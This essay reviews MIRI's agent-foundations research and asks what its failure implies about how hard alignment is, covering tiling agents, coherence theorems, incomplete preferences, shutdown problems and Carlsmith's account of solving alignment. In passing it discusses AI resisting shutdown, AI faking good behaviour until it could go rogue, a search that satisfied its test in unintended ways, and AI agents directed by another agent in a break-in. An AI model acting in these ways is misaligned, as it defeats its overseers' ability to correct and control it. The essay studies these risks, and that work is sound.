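MIRI may have posed some of its problems badly, by aiming at the wrong thing or by including a difficulty that will never arise with real AI. If so, a researcher who departs from MIRI's version may be correcting a mistake. Anyone who objects that newer programmes solve substitute problems is treating MIRI's versions as the standard.

### Designing an agent or understanding agents

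In his 2021 research plan, Wentworth wrote that MIRI had been asking "not-quite-the-right-questions". MIRI had asked how to build an AI with properties such as stable goals or corrigibility, whereas Wentworth wanted to know how agents work in general, including people, cats, markets, neural networks and bacteria. His main example was tiling agents, which approve the building of other agents like themselves. He saw them as a baseline model of evolution, to which one could add small mutations and then compare the results with how living things evolve. MIRI had instead studied formal theories that prove things about their successors' theories, and Wentworth thought nobody would choose that as the natural way to study evolution.

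Garrabrant, then at MIRI, disagreed in the comments. He divided MIRI's work into three periods (2001 to 2013, 2014 to 2016, and from 2017), which he named after Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and himself. He thought all three had aimed at agency in general, even though the people involved changed almost completely from one period to the next. He said MIRI used proof-based agents *because* it didn't much care what an agent was made of, and these were the models it could prove something about. Researchers interested in one particular kind of AI, he said, would have rejected them as too different from that kind.

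Wentworth granted that a general theory had always been in the background, but not that it had been the main goal. He thought logical induction probably applies even to the bacterium *E. coli*, but would add little there to what older theories already explain. It is useful mainly for agents that reason about themselves, and he didn't think someone looking for a general theory would focus so heavily on that topic.

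By the end they agreed that they differed over how central self-reference is. Garrabrant suggested that MIRI had studied the narrower class of "reflective agents". Wentworth said that his research would be much more like MIRI's if he expected self-reference to be the bottleneck, but he expected it to become far easier once the rest of the theory was in place. Each endorsed the other's research. They also agreed that one can probably understand a bacterium's agency without fully understanding a person's, but not the reverse. Wentworth would therefore distrust any solution to the tiling problem that didn't include a good deal of general theory.

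If Wentworth is right about the order in which the problems must be solved, work on abstraction isn't a substitute for work on tiling. But neither researcher had a result that settled the order.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

MIRI's models usually make three simplifying assumptions: the agent has unlimited computing power, it acts on proofs, and it is the only agent in its world. Soares's *MIRI's Approach* (2015) defends the first assumption with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but he based this partly on the claim that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves do not. In 1950 Shannon showed how a machine could play perfectly by exhaustive search, although no computer beat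 the world champion until 1997. A faster machine would not have helped Poe, because he didn't know what it should compute. Soares thought alignment was in the same state, since nobody could write a safe program even for a computer the size of Jupiter.

One reader of *MIRI's Approach* objected that more computing power might make the problem harder. An agent that can look very far ahead has to value very complex futures, so it might be easier to start with a small agent and extend its model of the world and its values together. Soares answered that one can always leave the extra power unused. A designer can do that, but the objection still has some force against the method of assuming unlimited computing power. Part of Wentworth's case for shared concepts is that limited minds have to summarise, and an agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need to.

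Is this the same move that MIRI criticises in others? Both sides replace the real problem with a simpler one. *Unbounded analysis*, an explanation of MIRI's method, gives two ways to tell when a simplification has gone wrong:

- **The confusing part has disappeared.** One could let an agent simulate its successor exactly and check everything it will do. But then the agent must be larger than its successor, which rules out self-improvement. A warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write.
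- **The confusing part has become a symbol.** A designer might add a term to the agent's utility for "all effects of damage to my own hardware" without giving any way to compute it.

These are good tests for newer work too. Nayebi's score for a working off-switch is a symbol of this kind when applied to a real AI, because nobody can yet compute which states of the AI's world model count as "off".

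MIRI criticises others for simplifying problems into ones they can solve, whereas its own simplifications typically left a problem it couldn't solve. This protects MIRI against the error of making a problem too easy, but a simplification can also introduce a difficulty that the original problem didn't have. *Unbounded analysis* acknowledges that this may have happened with proof-based agents, and challenges anyone who thinks so to show how probabilistic reasoning removes the difficulty. Demski and colleagues have since partly met that challenge, but only by making a strong assumption about how far an agent trusts its later reasoning.

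MIRI also chose problems partly for their tractability. According to *MIRI's Approach*, it looked for problems that were critical, that others were unlikely to solve, and that mathematicians could work on productively straight away. Garrabrant gives much the same explanation for the proof-based agents. Wentworth's complaint about researchers who search under the streetlight therefore applies to some degree to MIRI, although mathematicians do have to start with problems they can work on.

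The method has had at least one clear success. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates exactly when it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. Let $\varphi$ be the claim that both cooperate. If a proof of $\varphi$ exists, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, and ordinary arithmetic can verify this fact about the two programs:

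$$\Box\varphi \to \varphi$$

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves $\varphi$, so both cooperate. This is the same theorem that stops a proof-based agent from trusting its successor. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Christiano were among the six people who proved the result. The original FairBot searches through proofs of any length, but Andrew Critch later described a version that considers only proofs up to length $k$, and two copies of it cooperate if $k$ is large enough. Other researchers have since put this kind of game theory into Lean, so that a computer can check it. Critch's version is closer to a practical program, but working out how large $k$ must be for particular programs is still an open problem.

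The assumption of a single agent looks weaker than it did. In 2021 Garrabrant acknowledged that MIRI might have leaned slightly towards single, unified agents. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Levine notes that another AI agent, not a human, gave them the goal. MIRI's shutdown conditions require an agent to make sure the agents it builds obey the shutdown button, but don't cover agents it persuades.

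### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

MIRI's shutdown problem assumes an agent with a utility function. The usual justification is a family of results called coherence theorems, which are supposed to show that any agent without one will waste things it values. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem is the best known of the results that people cite. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached, and it has four axioms. Thornley's shutdown theorems also use two of them: completeness, which rules out gaps in an agent's preferences, and transitivity. The other two are:

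- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when one can represent it as maximising expected utility. The theorem gives no reason why an agent *should* satisfy them. For that, people use money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), in which Alice makes three trades:

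| Trade | Apples left | Oranges left | Price of an orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 1 | |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | 4 apples |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | 2 apples |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | 3 apples |

If Alice buys two oranges for four apples each, then sells one for two apples and the other for three, she ends up three apples short, whatever apples and oranges are worth to her. Yudkowsky claims that, in general, if no consistent set of prices fits someone's trades, they could have ended up with more of something and no less of anything else.

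Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), replied that no theorem establishes the claim people make about advanced AI. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Some related arguments are, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky relies on, shows that undominated policies maximise expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments make assumptions too. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), requires that the victim know in advance which decisions it will face and still end up paying for something it could have kept for free. He gives such an argument for completeness and for each of the other three axioms, but those three arguments assume completeness.

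So a lot depends on the money-pump argument for completeness. Imagine someone who owns a Fabergé egg and can swap it for their long-lost wedding album. They have no preference between the two, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't give them one. Suppose they take the album. They can then pay a dollar to swap it back for the egg, and they might, since they have no preference there either. If they do, they have the egg they started with and a dollar less.

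But they don't have to make the second swap. Thornley proposes the rule of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. This person has turned down the egg, so they won't accept the egg minus a dollar, and they keep the album. Thornley shows that an agent following this rule is safe from every pump of this kind and never has to act against a preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

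Yudkowsky was unimpressed, and compared the argument to pointing out that nobody can exploit a rock. Another commenter observed that an agent following the rule looks from the outside as if it had a complete ranking, because it sticks to whichever option it chose first. Thornley agreed that a single gap in an agent's preferences makes little difference, but said that an agent with many gaps may behave quite unlike a maximiser. He also narrowed his claim. He thought that people who simply try to build the most powerful agent they can might well get something close to a maximiser, but denied that coherence arguments make it likely that a powerful agent with incomplete preferences would later *turn into* one. His shutdown proposal needs only this narrower claim.

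Wentworth and Lorell attacked exactly that claim in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth had once argued that incomplete preferences were harmless, until Soares changed his mind. They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
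| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can miss a chance to get from mushroom to pepperoni, which both would like. Suppose they expect 20 chances to change mushroom to anchovy and 40 to change anchovy to pepperoni. John could agree to allow all of his 20, and David to allow half of his 40 at random. They would eat anchovy as often as before, but 20 mushroom pizzas would become pepperoni, and each of them would gain 20 points. The agreement gives the pair a more complete set of preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences like these has a reason to rewrite itself into a maximiser.

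They present this as a sketch. It requires John and David to expect the same offers, and to think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. Thornley answered that the loss comes from the veto. An agent following his rule may swap mushroom for anchovy, since it has no preference between them, and later swap anchovy for pepperoni. It just won't accept anything worse than what it gave up. To show that this agent would rewrite itself, critics need an example in which it prefers the rewritten version, and the pizza example doesn't provide one.

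On the evidence so far, giving up completeness is a legitimate way to approach the shutdown problem. Soares and colleagues themselves suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. But even without a theorem requiring complete preferences, training may push an AI towards them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that developers align AI systems using the choices of people who generally have to pick one of two answers and can't reply that the two aren't comparable.

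Researchers can also study the question in existing models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) elicits preferences from language models and computes utilities from them. To tell a gap in preferences from indifference, such a study would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then prefers it.

Rohin Shah raised a different objection, which would matter even if every capable agent were a maximiser. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that ranks that exact history above all others. A robot that twitches forever could be a perfect maximiser of twitching. Coherence alone therefore doesn't imply that an AI will seek power or resist shutdown. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that the arguments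 still imply a pressure in that direction. This seems plausible for an AI that already has goals about the outside world and loses something when they conflict. But then the danger comes mainly from its having such goals, which depends on how people train it.

### From design to training

In 2015 MIRI assumed that people would design at least the critical parts of an advanced AI. Soares expected any highly reliable system to need some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency. MIRI's problems fit that assumption, since they are about what a designer should write. Companies now train neural networks instead. Nobody writes the part that models the world, so even if someone found a perfect formula for making "diamond" keep referring to the right things, there would be no obvious place to put it.

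A critical reviewer of a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares argued that this should have changed their conclusions more than it did. The book treats the fact that people grow AIs rather than craft them as a reason to expect alien values. But Yudkowsky had reached much the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft them. If the conclusion holds either way, the reviewer reasoned, how people build AI can't be important evidence for it.

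A defender of MIRI answered that even a carefully designed AI might not keep its goals as it learns to think better. Training adds a second problem, because developers don't choose the goals directly and may get an AI that pursues something other than what they rewarded. On this account, deep learning made Yudkowsky more pessimistic because it added the second problem without removing the first. The first problem doesn't depend on a sudden burst of self-improvement, since people routinely change how they think, and their values sometimes change with it.

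The answer deals with the charge of inconsistency, but it also implies that MIRI's original problems cover only part of what is now hard. MIRI was aware of the rest. *MIRI's Approach* describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its board as a radio aerial and amplified the signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. Soares concluded that a search can satisfy a test in ways its designers never imagined, which is a fair description of the trouble with training. MIRI's formal problems, however, mostly concerned agents whose goals were already written down.

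By this measure, some departures from MIRI are improvements. ARC requires a method that works on whatever gradient descent produces, which is closer to developers' current problem than writing a diamond maximiser from scratch. It is still fair to ask whether a trained system that helps to train the next one is reflectively stable, but an answer that requires the first system to reason in a known formal theory will be of little use.

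### Theory without experiments

Outsiders doubted MIRI's style of research long before its leaders lost hope. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had twelve anonymous reviewers, eight of them external, assess recent MIRI papers, and wrote that it had strong reservations about the research. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, called the reviewers' reports a very valuable record of expert responses.

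The broadest criticism is that the whole approach isn't tested against evidence. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, wrote that it was hard even to imagine how experiments would be relevant, because powerful agents don't exist yet and researchers lack understanding rather than data. A critic replied that for every mathematical model that captures something real, a vast number of equally elegant ones don't, and only observation can tell them apart. Researchers can already observe people and language models, which are both somewhat agent-like. Soares expects the first general AIs to be tangled messes with no clearly separate goal, and the critic asked why a theory of agents should apply to those systems if it doesn't apply to people or to current AI.

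History partly supports the defenders. Turing and Church worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a modern one. Probability theory produced paradoxes for centuries until Kolmogorov and others gave it proper foundations, and it is now basic to AI. The critic answered that people remember the few theories that turned out to be useful, and that even the useful scientific ones had to be corrected by experiments. Computation may also be unusual in having such a simple theory. Richard Ngo made a similar point about a comparison with early astronomers, who were wrong that planets move in circles but right to look for a simple rule. He argued that planets happen to follow a simple rule, but someone who wants to know what makes a start-up succeed will learn more by trying things.

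Whether precise laws can describe agency, as they do planetary motion, or whether it is more like running a business is partly an empirical question, so the best reply to the critics is to produce testable theories. Wentworth accepts this, since he wants a working tool that measures abstractions. Thornley's proposal began as theorems and has already been tested on trained models, where some results differed from the theory's predictions.

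MIRI had an argument for working on paper rather than experimenting with existing AI. Although *Unbounded analysis* warns that an error can easily survive when nobody can run the program, it also claims that current AI algorithms are a poor fit for showing how advanced agents would behave. According to a note on that passage, "current" referred to a decade ago, and nobody can now make the claim with confidence. When MIRI chose its method, no AI could write software, reason about its own shutdown or train another model. Theorists who want to know whether an agent preserves its goals in a successor can now at least observe an agent trying to do so.

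## What does MIRI's failure show if others work on different problems?

Some people treat MIRI's record as evidence about alignment itself. In one forum exchange, a participant noted that MIRI had been the first to fund AI safety research and still had money for it, but no longer thought it worth funding. The participant argued that this judgement should weigh on any discussion of other approaches. The retreat was less complete than that, since MIRI (2024) wrote at the end of that year that it still supported some alignment research. Written out in full, the argument from MIRI's record has five steps:

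1. MIRI seriously tried to solve these problems.
2. It failed.
3. The best explanation of the failure is the problems themselves.
4. Alignment requires solving them.
5. So alignment is intrinsically hard, meaning hard whoever tries, however many try and however they frame it.

MIRI's own leaders do not assert all of this.

### Who believes which step

When the agent-foundations team left, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had made "a true attempt" at one of humanity's most crucial challenges. That seems fair, but the attempt was small. Garrabrant estimated that, on average over the decade to 2021, about four people at MIRI did agent-foundations research publicly enough for outsiders to judge their progress. Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus only from 2013 to 2017, and MIRI did not try to expand the team in 2021 and 2022.

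MIRI's attempt failed in the sense that Soares and Yudkowsky stopped expecting significant results in the time they thought was left. They did not find that results were impossible. A team that expects to need thirty years and thinks it has ten would reach the same conclusion about a solvable problem.

The claim that the problems themselves explain the failure has much less support. Soares couldn't say whether the difficulty of the problem caused the separate programme begun in 2017 to fail, and the announcement about the agent-foundations team gives no diagnosis beyond slow progress. In 2022 Soares called alignment "normally hard" and blamed neglect, predicting "death by problem not assailed" rather than by a problem that was too hard. He counted three to six people doing the kind of research he had in mind when he wrote about MIRI-supported work on the theory of minds.

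Yudkowsky comes closer to asserting this step. He has cited MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that lets people shut it down as evidence that corrigibility is unnatural for goal-directed reasoning. But this was one of more than forty reasons for pessimism that he listed in 2022, and he wrote that none of them concerned anything impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He compared the knowledge in such a textbook to a change in how neural networks are built. For decades, most networks computed each neuron's output with a complicated function called a sigmoid, which works badly when there are many layers. The function that replaced it just outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Anyone could have tried it, but researchers took decades to find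 and adopt it.

Yudkowsky's main worry was that people won't have decades, and that they must succeed the first time an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. He expected that they would solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. MIRI's record is poor evidence about this kind of difficulty, because its researchers could discard a failed theorem and try another as often as they liked. They found the theory itself hard. Someone could solve the theory and still fail on the first real attempt, or succeed on that attempt with very little theory.

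Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that alignment requires solving MIRI's problems, since each solution covers a gap that the others leave. Kosoy accepts the weaker claim that any serious approach needs a mathematical theory of agents, but others reject even that.

### What different kinds of progress would show

If someone solved one of MIRI's problems as MIRI posed it, without adding an assumption that made it much easier, that would show the problem was solvable, and MIRI's failure would more likely reflect its methods, size or luck. The problem could still have been hard, since whoever solved it would have started from MIRI's results and might have needed many more years. Comparing MIRI with outsiders would also be difficult, because Demski, who has stayed closest to the original question of how agents can trust their successors, was on MIRI's team until 2024.

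A solution to an easier problem might instead be good enough for safety. In that case MIRI's problem may be as hard as ever, but its difficulty no longer matters much because alignment doesn't require solving it. Whether the easier solution is enough can depend on the AI. Training an agent to stop when asked may be enough while people can see everything it builds, but may not be once it can set up other agents that nobody is watching.

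If solving the easier problem isn't enough for safety, progress on it is no evidence that alignment is tractable. The researchers' choice of an easier problem is also only weak evidence that the original was too hard, because funding and career incentives draw people to problems on which they can show results. Suppose researchers would switch to an easier problem 90% of the time if the original were intractable and 30% of the time if it were tractable. Seeing them switch should then raise someone's belief that the original is intractable from 50% to 75%. If incentives would make them switch 70% of the time even when the original is tractable, that belief should rise only to 56%.

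It may be hard to tell which of these has happened. A commenter on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update worried that the next few years might bring apparent progress that most people couldn't distinguish from real progress. The commenter argued that if MIRI had staked everything on the message that alignment is hard, it would then lose credibility even if the progress was an illusion. Another commenter thought MIRI should say what it believed anyway, because if it turned out to be wrong about how hard real progress is, people *should* trust it less on other topics and give more trust to whoever judged that better.

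### What forty researcher-years are worth

In 2021, soon after Wentworth published a research plan and gave it better than even odds of working in time, Garrabrant suggested that MIRI's slow progress should lower those odds, because he thought MIRI had been aiming at nearly the same target. He proposed that Wentworth update at least as much as if MIRI had spent half as long working on exactly Wentworth's plan. He didn't consider this a very large update, since only about four people had been doing MIRI's work. He also thought Wentworth's goal might well get significantly more attention over the next decade than it had over the last.

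Four people working for ten years make 40 researcher-years, or 20 after Garrabrant's discount. A simple calculation shows what these might be worth. Suppose that one of two hypotheses is true, and that they start out equally likely:

- This kind of work will never solve the problem.
- Each researcher-year has the same small chance $r$ of solving it.

Under the second hypothesis, the chance of getting through $N$ researcher-years without a solution is about $e^{-rN}$. After that much failure, the probability of the first hypothesis is

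$$P(\text{never}\mid N \text{ years without a solution})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-rN}}$$

| Chance of success per researcher-year | Average wait for a team of four | "Never" after 40 researcher-years | "Never" after 20 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 100 years | 52% | 51% |
| 1% | 25 years | 60% | 55% |
| 5% | 5 years | 88% | 73% |

Garrabrant's discount lowers the result by 5 percentage points if the rate is 1%, and by 15 if it is 5%. Switching between those rates changes the result by 28 points before the discount and 18 after it. The result depends only on $r$ multiplied by $N$, so halving the number of years has the same effect as halving the rate. Nobody knows the rate to within a factor of two. The result therefore depends more on how quickly one would expect a few good researchers to succeed than on how closely MIRI's target matched Wentworth's.

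The top row uses Soares's guess that the approaches of people like Kosoy and Garrabrant would take about a century at the pace of the previous decade. If that is right, MIRI's failure was to be expected and is almost no evidence about whether the problem is solvable. But it does count against more optimistic guesses. Someone who began with even odds between the 5% rate and the 0.25% rate should now be 87% confident in the slower one. So four people probably can't do this in a few years, but that doesn't settle whether many more people could. Soares thought that if fifty people were trying, one of them might find an idea that led to solving the whole problem. At his implied rate, fifty people would need about eight years on average, if their efforts simply added up.

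The result also depends on the starting odds. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky thinks alignment is impossible in principle, so even odds on "never" may be too high. Someone who starts at 10% ends up at 14% with the 1% rate and 45% with the 5% rate, before any discount.

Even a high probability of "never" would not show that the problem is intrinsically hard. "Never" means only that *this kind of work* won't succeed, which would also be true if MIRI had framed the problem badly and another framing made it easy. The calculation also leaves out partial results, such as logical induction, and treats each researcher-year as an independent attempt, which is badly wrong if everyone at MIRI shared the same mistaken assumption.

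### Few people with similar ideas

A reader of MIRI's 2024 update argued that this may be what happened. The reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. In the late nineteenth century, physicists assumed that absolute rest existed and spent decades looking for the ether. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, even after Einstein had published it. When most people in a field share the wrong concepts, progress can seem impossible even if those concepts are the only obstacle. The reader thought that people could solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years, and that having more people start from different assumptions could speed this up.

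Suppose that, if the problem is solvable, there is a 50% chance that an assumption shared by everyone at MIRI ruled out success. At the 5% rate, 40 researcher-years of failure then raise the probability of "never" to 64% instead of 88%. Another 40 researcher-years of failure by the same group would add little evidence, raising the probability only to 66%, whereas 40 by a second group with independent assumptions would raise it to 76%.

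Soares reasoned about future research in much the same way. He doubted the key hypothesis behind natural abstractions, but said he would start to think the odds were favourable if he could say the same of a hundred largely uncorrelated agendas with two hundred people working on them. If each agenda independently had a 1% chance of success, for example, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63% with a hundred agendas and 5% with five. By this reasoning, one should expect a handful of agendas to fail even if the field as a whole could succeed.

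There are good replies to the argument from physics. Garrabrant pointed out that MIRI's agent-foundations staff changed almost completely from one period to the next, and he thinks they arrived at similar questions because the subject leads to them. This turnover makes it less likely that they were all repeating one person's mistake, although they worked at the same institution and many had read the same essays. The physicists also had precise measurements that were hard to reconcile with the ether, whereas alignment theorists have had few experiments that could show which of their concepts are wrong. And we remember Newton and Darwin, the reader's other examples of sudden progress, because they succeeded.

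Even if the argument is right, the field may not replace its concepts in time. Physicists took decades to give up the ether. MIRI forecast that nobody would solve alignment soon enough, and that could easily prove true if the field stays stuck with the wrong concepts. The argument works better as an objection to the claim that alignment is intrinsically hard than as a reason for optimism about the next few years.

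### Was MIRI to blame?

Kosoy blames MIRI more directly. MIRI paid for some of Kosoy's research, and Kosoy felt uncomfortable criticising it then, though MIRI never asked for silence. Kosoy credits it with important progress but thinks it missed a chance to do much more. In Kosoy's view, MIRI was something of an echo chamber, gave its founders' ideas too much weight, was badly organised and was too proud to engage properly with earlier research. It also looked for problems that suited its tools instead of the reverse. Kosoy considers its extreme pessimism overconfident, because a poor understanding of AI and agency is a good reason to worry but also a reason to be uncertain about everything, including how much time is left.

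Kosoy saw MIRI from the inside, so the criticism is informed, but Kosoy also leads a programme with different methods and has a stake in the answer. Kosoy's own work partly supports the criticism. Kosoy avoided the Löbian obstacle by borrowing from learning theory, so MIRI may have lost years by preferring proofs. But the new methods still face the problem of irreversible mistakes, which nobody has solved for a successor cleverer than its overseers. If MIRI's organisation and methods fully explained its failure, an outsider with better tools would probably have got further by now. MIRI's choices probably explain part of the failure, and the problems themselves explain the rest.

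MIRI has also misjudged the difficulty of alignment before. A commenter on the 2024 update argued with MIRI in 2011 because it seemed overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment. By 2024 the commenter thought MIRI was probably overconfident in the other direction, since nobody could be so certain this far ahead about how hard alignment is. The commenter still put the chance of doom from alignment failure at about 50%, counting the loss of most of the future's potential value as doom.

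In 2020 MIRI reported that its leaders were disappointed with its own research but no less pessimistic about everyone else's. This makes sense if MIRI failed because the problem is hard. If it failed because of a flawed theory or poor judgement about what to work on, the failure is a reason to discount its judgement of other people's plans. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right without seeing the detailed reasons. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), a commenter complained that they couldn't see the intuitions behind such confident pessimism about all technical approaches. The commenter thought this was a practical problem for MIRI too, because its campaign to halt AI development needs technical experts to agree that a halt is a better plan than working hard on alignment.

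### Ideas that came later

MIRI's failure can only count against the ideas it tried and ideas that resemble them. In the forum exchange about MIRI's funding, the second participant agreed that MIRI's old research would probably produce little of use, but did not extend that judgement to agent foundations in general. The participant was hopeful about natural abstractions, incomplete preferences, and two approaches from outside alignment. One is singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. The other is computational mechanics, which studies what a system must keep track of to predict a process. As far as the participant knew, natural abstractions was the only one of the four that Soares or Yudkowsky had paid attention to.

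The claim that MIRI never tried these ideas is doubtful for incomplete preferences, since Soares had thought about them enough to change Wentworth's mind, though he had not seen Thornley's version or the experiments. The claim is stronger for the two imported approaches. But if MIRI never tried an idea, its record gives no reason to expect that idea to succeed or fail.

Inferring from MIRI's failure that the problems are hard may also affect later evidence, by discouraging people from working on them. One reader of the 2024 update thought that MIRI had probably done harm by giving up, because it demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem, and Kosoy has made a similar complaint. If they are right, slow progress in agent foundations since then partly reflects how few people have tried, and treating it as further evidence of difficulty would count MIRI's pessimism twice.

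### How much does alignment require?

Even if MIRI's problems are as hard as they look, alignment might need only part of what MIRI wanted. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent agents, can safely get the main benefits from them, and avoid losing control. In his definition, people lose control if AIs acting against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. People could also succeed without solving the problem, either avoiding it by never building such agents or handling it by using them only for restricted tasks such as mathematical research.

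Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment deliberately leaves out several stricter standards. It doesn't require people to know how to scale up safely to the most powerful AI physically possible, or how to stay safe forever, and it doesn't require the AI's motives to be perfect. This makes alignment easier to solve, but a solution guarantees less. One company could meet the definition too late, after another company's AI had already escaped.

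MIRI's four problems look different by this standard:

- **Reflective stability:** MIRI wanted trust that lasts through any number of successors. Carlsmith would have the first superintelligent systems work out how to build the next ones safely, or report that they can't. If they fail despite trying their hardest, people wouldn't have done any better. The long chain of successors shrinks to one or a few steps, but people still have to know that the first such system is trying its hardest and reporting honestly.
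- **Value specification:** In a summary of the series to which the essay belongs, Carlsmith argues that nobody needs to build a "sovereign" AI with long-term goals that people would be happy to see it pursue without limit. An AI that follows instructions safely will do, even if its motives are otherwise flawed.
- **Ontology identification:** The AI's concepts don't have to match ours exactly. Carlsmith compares them to those of image classifiers, which often do fairly well on unfamiliar pictures although they probably sort images quite differently from people. An AI has to get things right only where it has a real chance of successfully going rogue. But an agent that searches hard for the best plan also tends to find the cases where its concepts and ours come apart.
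- **Corrigibility:** This matters more on Carlsmith's plan than on one that gives an AI perfect values, since the plan relies on AIs continuing to follow instructions.

Carlsmith does not think that any of this makes alignment easy. Developers can train and test an AI only where it couldn't get away with going rogue, and its good behaviour then has to carry over, on the first critical try, to situations where it could. Soares thinks a similar step will go wrong in a sharp left turn. Carlsmith wants developers to make sure that the AI isn't faking good behaviour, and to learn enough about how AIs generalise to have good grounds for confidence that the behaviour will carry over. So the claim that alignment requires solving MIRI's problems is too strong, but people still need answers about trust and corrigibility that are good enough for the first dangerous systems. MIRI's failure to find general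 answers is only modest evidence about how hard it would be to find these more limited ones.

Much then depends on how useful an AI can be before it becomes dangerous. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to help a lot with safety but can't take over, given the precautions around them. Yudkowsky denied in 2022 that any AI could be weak enough to be safe and still strong enough to stop others from building a dangerous one. Carlsmith's standard for usefulness is less demanding, since it includes help with research, monitoring and coordination.

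If there is such a sweet spot, MIRI's forty researcher-years are a poor guide to future progress, because AIs could do far more of the same kind of work in much less time. Soares and Fallenstein objected in 2014 that an AI with a motive to deceive people should not be trusted with this work. Carlsmith takes that risk seriously, and is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods. Mathematical agent foundations can partly be checked this way. A computer can check that a theorem about trustworthy successors follows from its assumptions, but people would still have to judge whether a real AI satisfies those assumptions.
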